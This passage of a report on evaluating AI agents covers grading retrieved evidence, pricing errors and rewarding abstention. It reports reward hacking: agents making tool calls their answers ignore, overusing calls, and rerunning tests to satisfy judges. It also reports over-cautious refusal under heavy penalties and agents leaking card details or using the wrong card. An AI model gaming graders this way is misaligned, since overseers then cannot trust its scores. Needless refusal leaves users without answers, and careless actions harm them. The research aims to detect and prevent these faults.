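Training experiments show that this concern is realistic. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe what they call *tool-call hacking*, in which an agent earns its reward while its reasoning does not depend on what the tools return. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) reports an extreme case of overuse. A chemistry agent received a reward for making all the necessary tool calls and no penalty for extra ones. It made 18.33 calls per question when 3.15 were enough. Half were repeats, and in 97% of runs it used up its calls without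 answering.

The remedy there was to also reward *precision*, here the share of calls that were necessary. This brought the number of calls to within 0.1 of what the questions required. Kwok and colleagues similarly divide the relevant items an agent inspected by all the items it inspected, so opening everything lowers the score. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) warns that an agent could satisfy a judge by rerunning the same test command. It deducts points for such reruns but never awards points for avoiding them, so the rule does not create a new way to earn reward.

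A reward can also depend on both the answer and the evidence. In one experiment, Kwok and colleagues gave credit for evidence only when the answer was correct. The share of correct answers with enough evidence rose from 83.7% to 94.6%, and accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.7%. Accuracy would probably not have improved if the agent had learned only to make lookups that didn't inform its answers.

A leaderboard's cost column also discourages unnecessary lookups, but it cannot eliminate those made only to satisfy the grader, because a developer could still look for the cheapest one that passes. An evaluator can catch these by changing the retrieved evidence and checking whether the agent responds to the change.

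Ma and colleagues do this during training. After each tool result, the agent states whether the result was helpful and cites the parts it used. The researchers replace the cited text with something irrelevant and measure how the model's probability of answering "helpful" changes:

reward = probability before − probability after

If the agent called a result unhelpful, the researchers replaced it with a plausible passage and rewarded a rise in the probability. They normally altered one step per run. Altering two made training more stable but cost more. The method tests the agent's opinion of the evidence, whereas a leaderboard would need to test the final answer.

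How the evaluator alters the page matters for that purpose. Two more invented agents, Willow and Yew, both have 5 p.m. as their stored answer, and the museum's website also lists 5 p.m. Willow uses the page and Yew ignores it.

| What the tool returns | Willow's answer | Yew's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original page, 5 p.m. | 5 p.m. | 5 p.m. |
| No page | 5 p.m. | 5 p.m. |
| Altered page, 6 p.m. | 6 p.m. | 5 p.m. |

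Changing the time distinguishes the agents, but removing the page does not, because its removal would not lead Willow to drop its stored answer. This applies the paired-environment test to a single recorded run.

Published results fit this pattern. Kwok and colleagues took 17 tasks that an agent had answered correctly with enough support and hid evidence from it. The agent's answer changed in only two. It may have ignored the evidence the first time, or it may have found the same information elsewhere. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested both kinds of alteration on three agents. Withholding a decisive record made the agents 37 to 45 percentage points less likely to act, though they still acted in about half of the runs. Changing the record so that it ruled out the action made them 55 to 70 points less likely to act, on a smaller set of cases.

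An agent can also have good reason to ignore an altered page, for instance if three other sources still list 5 p.m. The evaluator should alter every source of the fact, or accept a reply that mentions the conflict. The evaluator should also repeat some runs with unaltered pages, because an agent's answer can change by chance.

### The cost of grading evidence

Reading agent logs is fairly cheap. HAL's logs contain about 2.5 billion tokens from 21,730 runs, or 115,000 per run. At GPT-5's price of $1.25 per million input tokens, reading an average log once would cost about 14 cents, and reading them all once would cost $3,100, or 8% of the $40,000 spent on the runs. The estimate is rough, since a grader can skip repeated text but may need several passes to apply different rules.

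Searching for independent evidence adds to the cost. Zhao and colleagues paid $10 per thousand searches. At that price, one search for each of 34 claims would cost 34 cents per answer, plus the cost of reading the results.

*Mind2Web 2* took at least 1,000 hours of human labor to build, or nearly eight hours per task, compared with about two hours for a GAIA question. In return, its graders can handle answers that change from day to day.

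Altering evidence can be cheap or very expensive. The original run of Elm, the invented agent that makes 20 searches, cost 14.4 cents. Changing its last search result and asking for a new answer would cost about 4.6 cents if the prompt cache has expired. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) uses a far more thorough method that removes each search's ten documents one at a time and replays the run from that point. For Elm, this would take 200 replays and cost more than $8.

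The leaderboard operator normally pays for grading, and pays most for agents with long traces. This expense does not belong in the agent's cost column, because users do not pay it. Developers pay for any extra lookups the grading encourages, and users pay for them later through higher prices.

Operators can save money by grading a random sample of runs. With 100 runs, they can estimate the share of unsupported answers to within about 10 percentage points. They can then run altered-evidence tests only on agents whose traces look good.

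Grading a few traces early can also prevent waste. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 testing a TAU-bench agent before they found through trace analysis that its prompt contained examples from the test. They had to discard all of those results.

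## Scoring rules that charge for stale and harmful answers

A grader that reads the evidence can identify a stale answer, but someone still has to decide how much that answer should count against the money the agent saved. Readers of a chart of accuracy against cost have to make that judgment themselves. Several scoring rules combine errors and spending into one figure, but they differ widely in how much they penalize a mistake.

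### Cost per correct answer

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide what an attempt costs by the chance that it succeeds:

cost-of-pass = cost per attempt / probability of a correct answer

If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds with probability *R* needs 1/*R* attempts on average, so the formula gives the expected cost of getting one correct answer. This cost is infinite for an agent that never succeeds.

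Hazel, the invented agent that never looks anything up, costs 1 cent per question and is right 81% of the time in use. Juniper, which looks up every answer, costs 3 cents and is right 95% of the time. Their costs-of-pass are 1.2 and 3.2 cents, so Hazel wins easily. To beat it, Juniper would have to cost less than 1.17 cents per question. The rule leaves less than a fifth of a cent per question for lookups that prevent 14 errors in every hundred answers, which prices each error at about 1.2 cents.

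That is roughly the cost of asking Hazel again. Under this rule, a wrong answer does no harm in itself, and the user just retries. This makes sense for code that a program can test immediately. But a visitor who receives an old closing time doesn't know to ask again, and Hazel would give the same answer if they did.

Zellinger and Thomson (2025) make a similar objection in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*. An agent that answers 81% of questions correctly will not necessarily get any particular question right on 81% of its attempts. Erol and colleagues avoid part of this problem by estimating the success rate for each question separately. They also use a human expert's fee whenever it is lower than the model's cost-of-pass. If Hazel always gets a question wrong, its cost-of-pass is infinite and the expert's fee applies. If each agent is either always right or always wrong on a given question,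 Juniper becomes cheaper once the expert charges more than about 15 cents, so the fee acts as a price for each error. But this assumes someone knows which answers to send to the expert, and stale answers are hard to spot.

### Prices for errors, delay and silence

Zellinger and Thomson set the price of a mistake directly. In their method, each question produces a loss:

loss = cost + (price of delay × seconds) + price of error if the answer is wrong + price of abstention if there is no answer

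Each price is what the organization using the model would pay to avoid that outcome. The paper suggests that an error in medical notes probably costs more than $100, while an error in a shop's search engine might cost $1.

For medical diagnosis, they estimate the price of an error from malpractice claims. They multiply a payout of about $500,000 by the chance that a diagnostic error leads to a claim, roughly 1 in 1,500, and get $333. This figure covers only legal claims and leaves out any harm to the patients in the other 1,499 cases, so the full cost to society could be much higher.

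To see how such prices affect model choice, they tested six models on 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. The three reasoning models made far fewer errors but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question. When delay cost nothing, the reasoning models had the lower loss once an error cost more than 20 cents. (The paper's abstract says 1 cent, which conflicts with its detailed results.) When a minute of delay cost $10, the break-even price of an error rose to about $100.

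Twenty cents is a low threshold, since a mistake costs that much if a worker earning only $2.40 an hour needs five minutes to redo the failed task. Zellinger and Thomson conclude that organizations automating meaningful work should usually choose the most powerful model available. Their questions have answers that don't change, so the extra money bought reasoning rather than lookups, but the same cost comparison applies to lookups.

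They also tested cascades, in which a small model answers first and passes the question to a large one if its confidence in its answer is low. Sending every question straight to the large model was generally better once an error cost more than 10 cents. However, a cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B, which was better at judging its own answers, beat the large model in most scenarios, including some where an error cost $10,000. Llama 3.1 405B also graded the answers, which may have helped it slightly. Similarly, an agent that chooses when to make a lookup can save money safely only if it can identify which of its stored answers are doubtful.

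### Two agents on three tests

Leaving out delay and abstention, an agent's average loss is

average loss = cost + *L* × error rate

where *L* is the price of error. Juniper costs 2 cents more than Hazel, so it has the lower loss when *L* is greater than 2 cents divided by the reduction in the error rate. The table uses the error rates from the earlier calculation of what a lookup is worth. Each loss is per question, with Hazel's first and the lower one in bold.

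| | In use | Stable questions only | Old key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | 19%, 5% | 10%, 5% | 10%, 14.5% |
| An error costs 10¢ | **2.9¢**, 3.5¢ | **2.0¢**, 3.5¢ | **2.0¢**, 4.5¢ |
| An error costs 25¢ | 5.8¢, **4.3¢** | **3.5¢**, 4.3¢ | **3.5¢**, 6.6¢ |
| An error costs $1 | 20¢, **8¢** | 11¢, **8¢** | **11¢**, 17.5¢ |
| An error costs $20 | $3.81, **$1.03** | $2.01, **$1.03** | **$2.01**, $2.93 |
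| Juniper wins when *L* exceeds | 14¢ | 40¢ | Never |

In actual use, checking is worthwhile once an error costs more than about 14 cents. On the stable questions, the threshold is 40 cents, so a buyer who relied on them and whose errors cost 25 cents would wrongly choose the agent that skips checks.

With the old key, Juniper loses at every price of error *L*, and Hazel's lead grows as *L* rises. A cautious buyer who sets a high *L* would therefore get the strongest recommendation for Hazel, the agent that never checks. Putting a price on errors cannot correct for a frozen key, because the formula multiplies that price by whatever error rates the key produces.

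*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect with the airline tasks in TAU-bench, where earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks. Agents' stated confidence matched their results noticeably better on the 26 sound tasks, because the faulty answer key had made agents look overconfident when they were right.

Delay raises the error cost at which checking becomes worthwhile. If a lookup takes five seconds and the user values time at $10 an hour, the wait adds 1.4 cents. Checking is then worthwhile for Juniper only if an error in use would cost more than 24 cents.

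The same formula makes published results easier to interpret. In Vals AI's October finance test, Claude Opus 5.5 cost $8.93 more per question than GLM 5.3 Flash and was 0.74 percentage points more accurate. Even if that small difference is real, Claude is worth the extra money only when an error costs more than about $1,200.

### An extra charge for stale answers

So far, a stale answer costs the same as any other wrong answer. An operator could charge for it separately:

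average loss = cost + *L* × share wrong + *S* × share stale + *A* × share unanswered

Stale answers already count as wrong, so *S* is added to the usual penalty for a wrong answer, and *A* is the penalty for abstaining. *S* should be positive if users are less likely to notice a stale answer than other mistakes. Someone told that a museum closes at 3 a.m. will probably question it, but someone given an outdated closing time of 5 p.m. may find the same time in an old guidebook and believe it. *S* could also be negative. Last month's price for a hotel room may be close enough to the current one to be useful, while an invented price may not be.

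The surcharge can be based on age, so that it grows the longer an answer has been out of date. This judges an agent's diligence fairly, because a change made an hour ago may not have reached any page the agent could find. But age is a poor measure of harm. A change made this morning can make a visitor waste $20, while a change made two years ago may lose a quiz player only a cent, yet the surcharge would be larger for the quiz answer.

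A buyer needs a penalty based on the harm of acting on the answer, which can vary even for the same fact. A visitor told that the museum closes at 5 p.m. may miss an hour in the galleries if it now closes at 6 p.m., but may find the doors locked if it now closes at 4 p.m.

To apply an extra penalty to stale answers, the operator has to distinguish them from other errors. Singh and colleagues identify freshness errors in ChurnBench by grading each answer twice, once against what was true when the system last refreshed the data and once against what was true at the time of the test. They argue that the distinction shows developers what to fix, because a better refresh schedule can prevent freshness errors, while an answer that was never true suggests a problem with the model.

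The penalty should depend on the agent's final answer, because a retrieval score can miss errors caused by outdated statements. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested agent memories on 468 facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. An ordinary similarity search put an outdated statement first for 53% of the questions and a statement about the wrong fact first for only 0.6%. Two other memory designs had identical top results for every question, but one also returned old versions further down. When the statements had no dates, these old versions lowered the accuracy of two models reading them by 29.5 and 65.6 percentage points.

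An agent also should not lose points for changes that happen after it replies. *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday online tasks, reports that one set of saved results scored 68.98% at first, 63.01% when judged 20 days later and 61.42% after 30 days, as prices and availability changed on the web. Dated answer keys, such as LiveSearch's, avoid this problem.

### Errors that cost more than a wrong answer

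Kapoor and colleagues noted that web benchmarks give a score of zero to both a harmless refusal and a leaked credit card. They also found agents using the wrong credit card to book flights. A single penalty for all errors also fails to separate harmless failures from harmful ones. The next table gives illustrative penalties for a task in which the agent buys a museum ticket.

| Outcome | Usual score | Loss to the user |
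|---|---|---|
| Buys the right ticket | 1 | $0 |
| Declines and explains why | 0 | $2 |
| Buys a ticket for a tour that no longer runs | 0 | $20 |
| Posts the user's card details online | 0 | $500 |

Suppose one agent declines 10% of tasks, another leaks card details on 1%, and both complete the rest. The second is more accurate, at 99% against 90%, but its failures cost an average of $5 per task, compared with 20 cents for the first.

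Some benchmarks use points instead of dollars. Rabanser and colleagues multiply the chance that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of its violations. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), which tests financial agents, deducts points for factual errors according to their effect on the answer. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) applies severity weights to medical advice. The last two columns show how each scale would compare an agent that makes 20 minor errors with one that makes 4 severe ones.

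| Scale | Minor | Moderate | Severe | 20 minor errors | 4 severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| *AgenticFinBench* | 3 | 12 | 25 | 60 | 100 |
| *First, do NOHARM* | 1 | 8 | 24 | 20 | 96 |

The agent with severe errors beats the agent with minor ones on the reliability scale but loses to it on the other two. The benchmarks cover different kinds of harm, so their weights don't have to match, but the choice of scale can decide which agent wins.

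Two other scoring rules from these benchmarks would help with stale answers. *AgenticFinBench* penalizes errors with the same root cause only once. Under that rule, an agent that relied on an old closing time would be penalized once, even if the error spoiled both the lunch booking and the bus connection in an itinerary. *First, do NOHARM* also counts omissions, so a model can't avoid a penalty by leaving out advice that the patient needed.

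Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging can hide rare disasters. An agent that does catastrophic harm in 1% of tasks can still score 0.99 out of 1. Measuring harm in dollars reduces this problem, since a 1% chance of losing $10,000 adds $100 to the average loss. But the disaster may never occur in a short test. An event with a 1% chance per task does not occur in 37% of 100-task tests, so the operator should also list severe failures separately.

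### Credit for abstaining or giving a date

Ordinary grading encourages agents to guess, because a wrong answer costs no more than a blank one. To remove that incentive, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses

penalty = *t* / (1 − *t*)

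The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%. Some exams for people, including older versions of the American SAT, have used similar rules.

The threshold follows from the dollar prices. An agent should answer rather than abstain when its chance of being wrong, multiplied by *L*, is less than *A*, so

*t* = 1 − *A*/*L*

For a visitor who would lose $20 on a wasted trip and $2 on having to find the time elsewhere, the threshold is 90%.

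An agent with tools can also look the answer up. In the earlier example of the visitor and the quiz player, the stored closing time had a 39% chance of being out of date, and a lookup cost 2 cents. Suppose also that the lookup is right 95% of the time and that, in the quiz, giving no answer costs 1 cent, the same as giving a wrong one.

| | Visitor's expected loss | Quiz player's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
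| Give the stored answer | $7.80 | 0.4¢ |
| Say "I don't know" | $2.00 | 1¢ |
| Look it up | $1.02 | 2.1¢ |

The lookup is best for the visitor, and the stored answer is best for the quiz player. A rule that rewards only abstention would teach the agent to leave the visitor without an answer even when it could look one up cheaply.

The agent can also give a dated answer, such as "5 p.m. as of last June". A grader with a history of the museum's hours can check whether 5 p.m. was correct last June. If it was, the charge should be lower than for "I don't know", perhaps $1.50 for this visitor. But if the charge were below $1.02, an agent could do better by adding a date to every stored answer than by opening the website. The charge should therefore be high enough that an agent does better by looking up the answer when it can easily do so. An answer that lists both the old and the new time deserves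 less credit than a correct one, because the visitor still has to find out which is right. Murshed labels such answers "hedged".

### Choosing a price when uses differ

All these rules are open to the objection that their weights are arbitrary. *First, do NOHARM* chose weights that kept its ranking stable when they were varied, but that stability does not show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* considers penalties based on real harm ideal but impractical, because harm depends on the use and the user. It argues that even an arbitrary threshold is fair if the instructions state it.

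Rankings can also look more stable than they are. *ClawProBench* (2026) combines a score for correct results with a score for how the agent worked, weighted 65% and 35%. Changing the weights to 50% each barely affected the overall ranking of 39 entries (rank correlation 0.96), but it moved one entry 14 places.

A ranking that leaves out the price of an error still implies one. Ranking by accuracy alone treats any reduction in errors as worth any amount of money, and ranking by cost-of-pass implies a price of about a cent for each of Hazel's errors. An operator can instead publish rankings for a range of *L* and let readers find the row that fits their use. Zellinger and Thomson recommend this when prices are uncertain, and they found that the best model often stayed the same over a wide range of prices. They also prove that, under certain conditions, varying the prices picks out every point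 on the cost-accuracy frontier. Birch, which a coin toss between Ash and Cedar could beat, is not the best choice at any price. Ash has the lowest loss when an error costs less than 40 cents, and Cedar does above that.

A range of prices for an error is more useful than an average. If half of an agent's users are playing a quiz with 1 cent at stake and half are planning a $20 visit, the average price of an error is about $10. That average favors Juniper for everyone, although the quiz players would be better off with Hazel.

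Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, shows how much the penalty for wrong answers can matter on a current leaderboard. It subtracts wrong answers from right ones, doesn't penalize refusals, and plots the result against cost per task. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score is 46, so it must have got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's published error figures imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. The table recalculates both models' scores with different penalties for a wrong answer.

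| Points lost per wrong answer | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 1 | 54 | 46 |
| 9 | 18 | −130 |

Claude leads when the penalty is below about half a point, and Gemini leads above that. The models might have answered differently if they had known about the larger penalty. According to *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the questions do not depend on tools, so the scores reward a model for recognizing what it doesn't know but do not test whether it would look up the answer.

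### When refusing wins

Heavy penalties can make refusal the best strategy. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues told ten models that a correct answer would earn 1 point, abstaining would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose between 0.1 and 100. The models hardly abstained more as the penalty rose, even when told to use their confidence to decide. On Humanity's Last Exam, all ten had negative average scores at penalties of 10 or more. The researchers then applied the ideal threshold to each model's stated confidence and withheld the answers that fell below it. Every score improved, but all ten were still lower than the zero a program would get by refusing every question.

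The wording of the instructions can matter more than the penalty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which an explicit instruction about saying "I don't know" drastically reduced the share of questions that Llama 3 8B answered. An operator who changes the penalty and the wording together may therefore be measuring mostly the effect of the wording.

Rewards during training can have a stronger effect. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) trained a small model on school mathematics problems, with a reward for a correct answer and a guaranteed reward for "I don't know". When the reward for a correct answer was high enough compared with the guaranteed one, the trained model still answered at least 60% of the problems. When it was too low, the model answered at most 20%, although about 70% of its answers had been correct before training.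 A very high *L* also makes declining more attractive than trying, so training an agent to satisfy such a leaderboard could have a similar result.

Penalizing abstention reduces this risk. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained models on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. When declining an answerable question carried no penalty, the model became much too cautious and its accuracy on those questions fell sharply. Penalizing needless refusals restored much of that accuracy, and the larger of the two penalties tested worked better.

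Alder, another invented agent, never searches and declines any question whose answer could change. Suppose it declines 30% of questions, including the 10% whose answers have changed, and an error costs 50 cents.

| | Hazel | Juniper | Alder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per question | 1¢ | 3¢ | 1¢ |
| Correct | 81% | 95% | 63% |
| Wrong | 19% | 5% | 7% |
| Unanswered | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Stale-answer rate | 90% | 0% | 0% |
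| Loss if abstaining is free | 10.5¢ | 5.5¢ | **4.5¢** |
| Loss if abstaining costs 10¢ | 10.5¢ | **5.5¢** | 7.5¢ |

Alder wins when abstaining is free, although it answers fewer questions correctly than either of the others. Juniper wins once an abstention costs more than about 3 cents.

The stale-answer rate separates Hazel from Juniper and Alder but does not separate those two from each other. Murshed similarly warns about a measure of how often old and current facts appear together in an agent's search results. A memory system can improve that figure by deleting the current fact, so the study never reports it alone. A leaderboard should likewise show the stale-answer rate beside cost, accuracy and the share of unanswered questions.

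Publishing these four columns also lets readers apply their own prices, as long as the answer key is current and the test includes items whose answers have changed. The operator should list how many such items there are. If an agent gives the old answer on 10 of 50, its measured stale-answer rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 11% and 33%.
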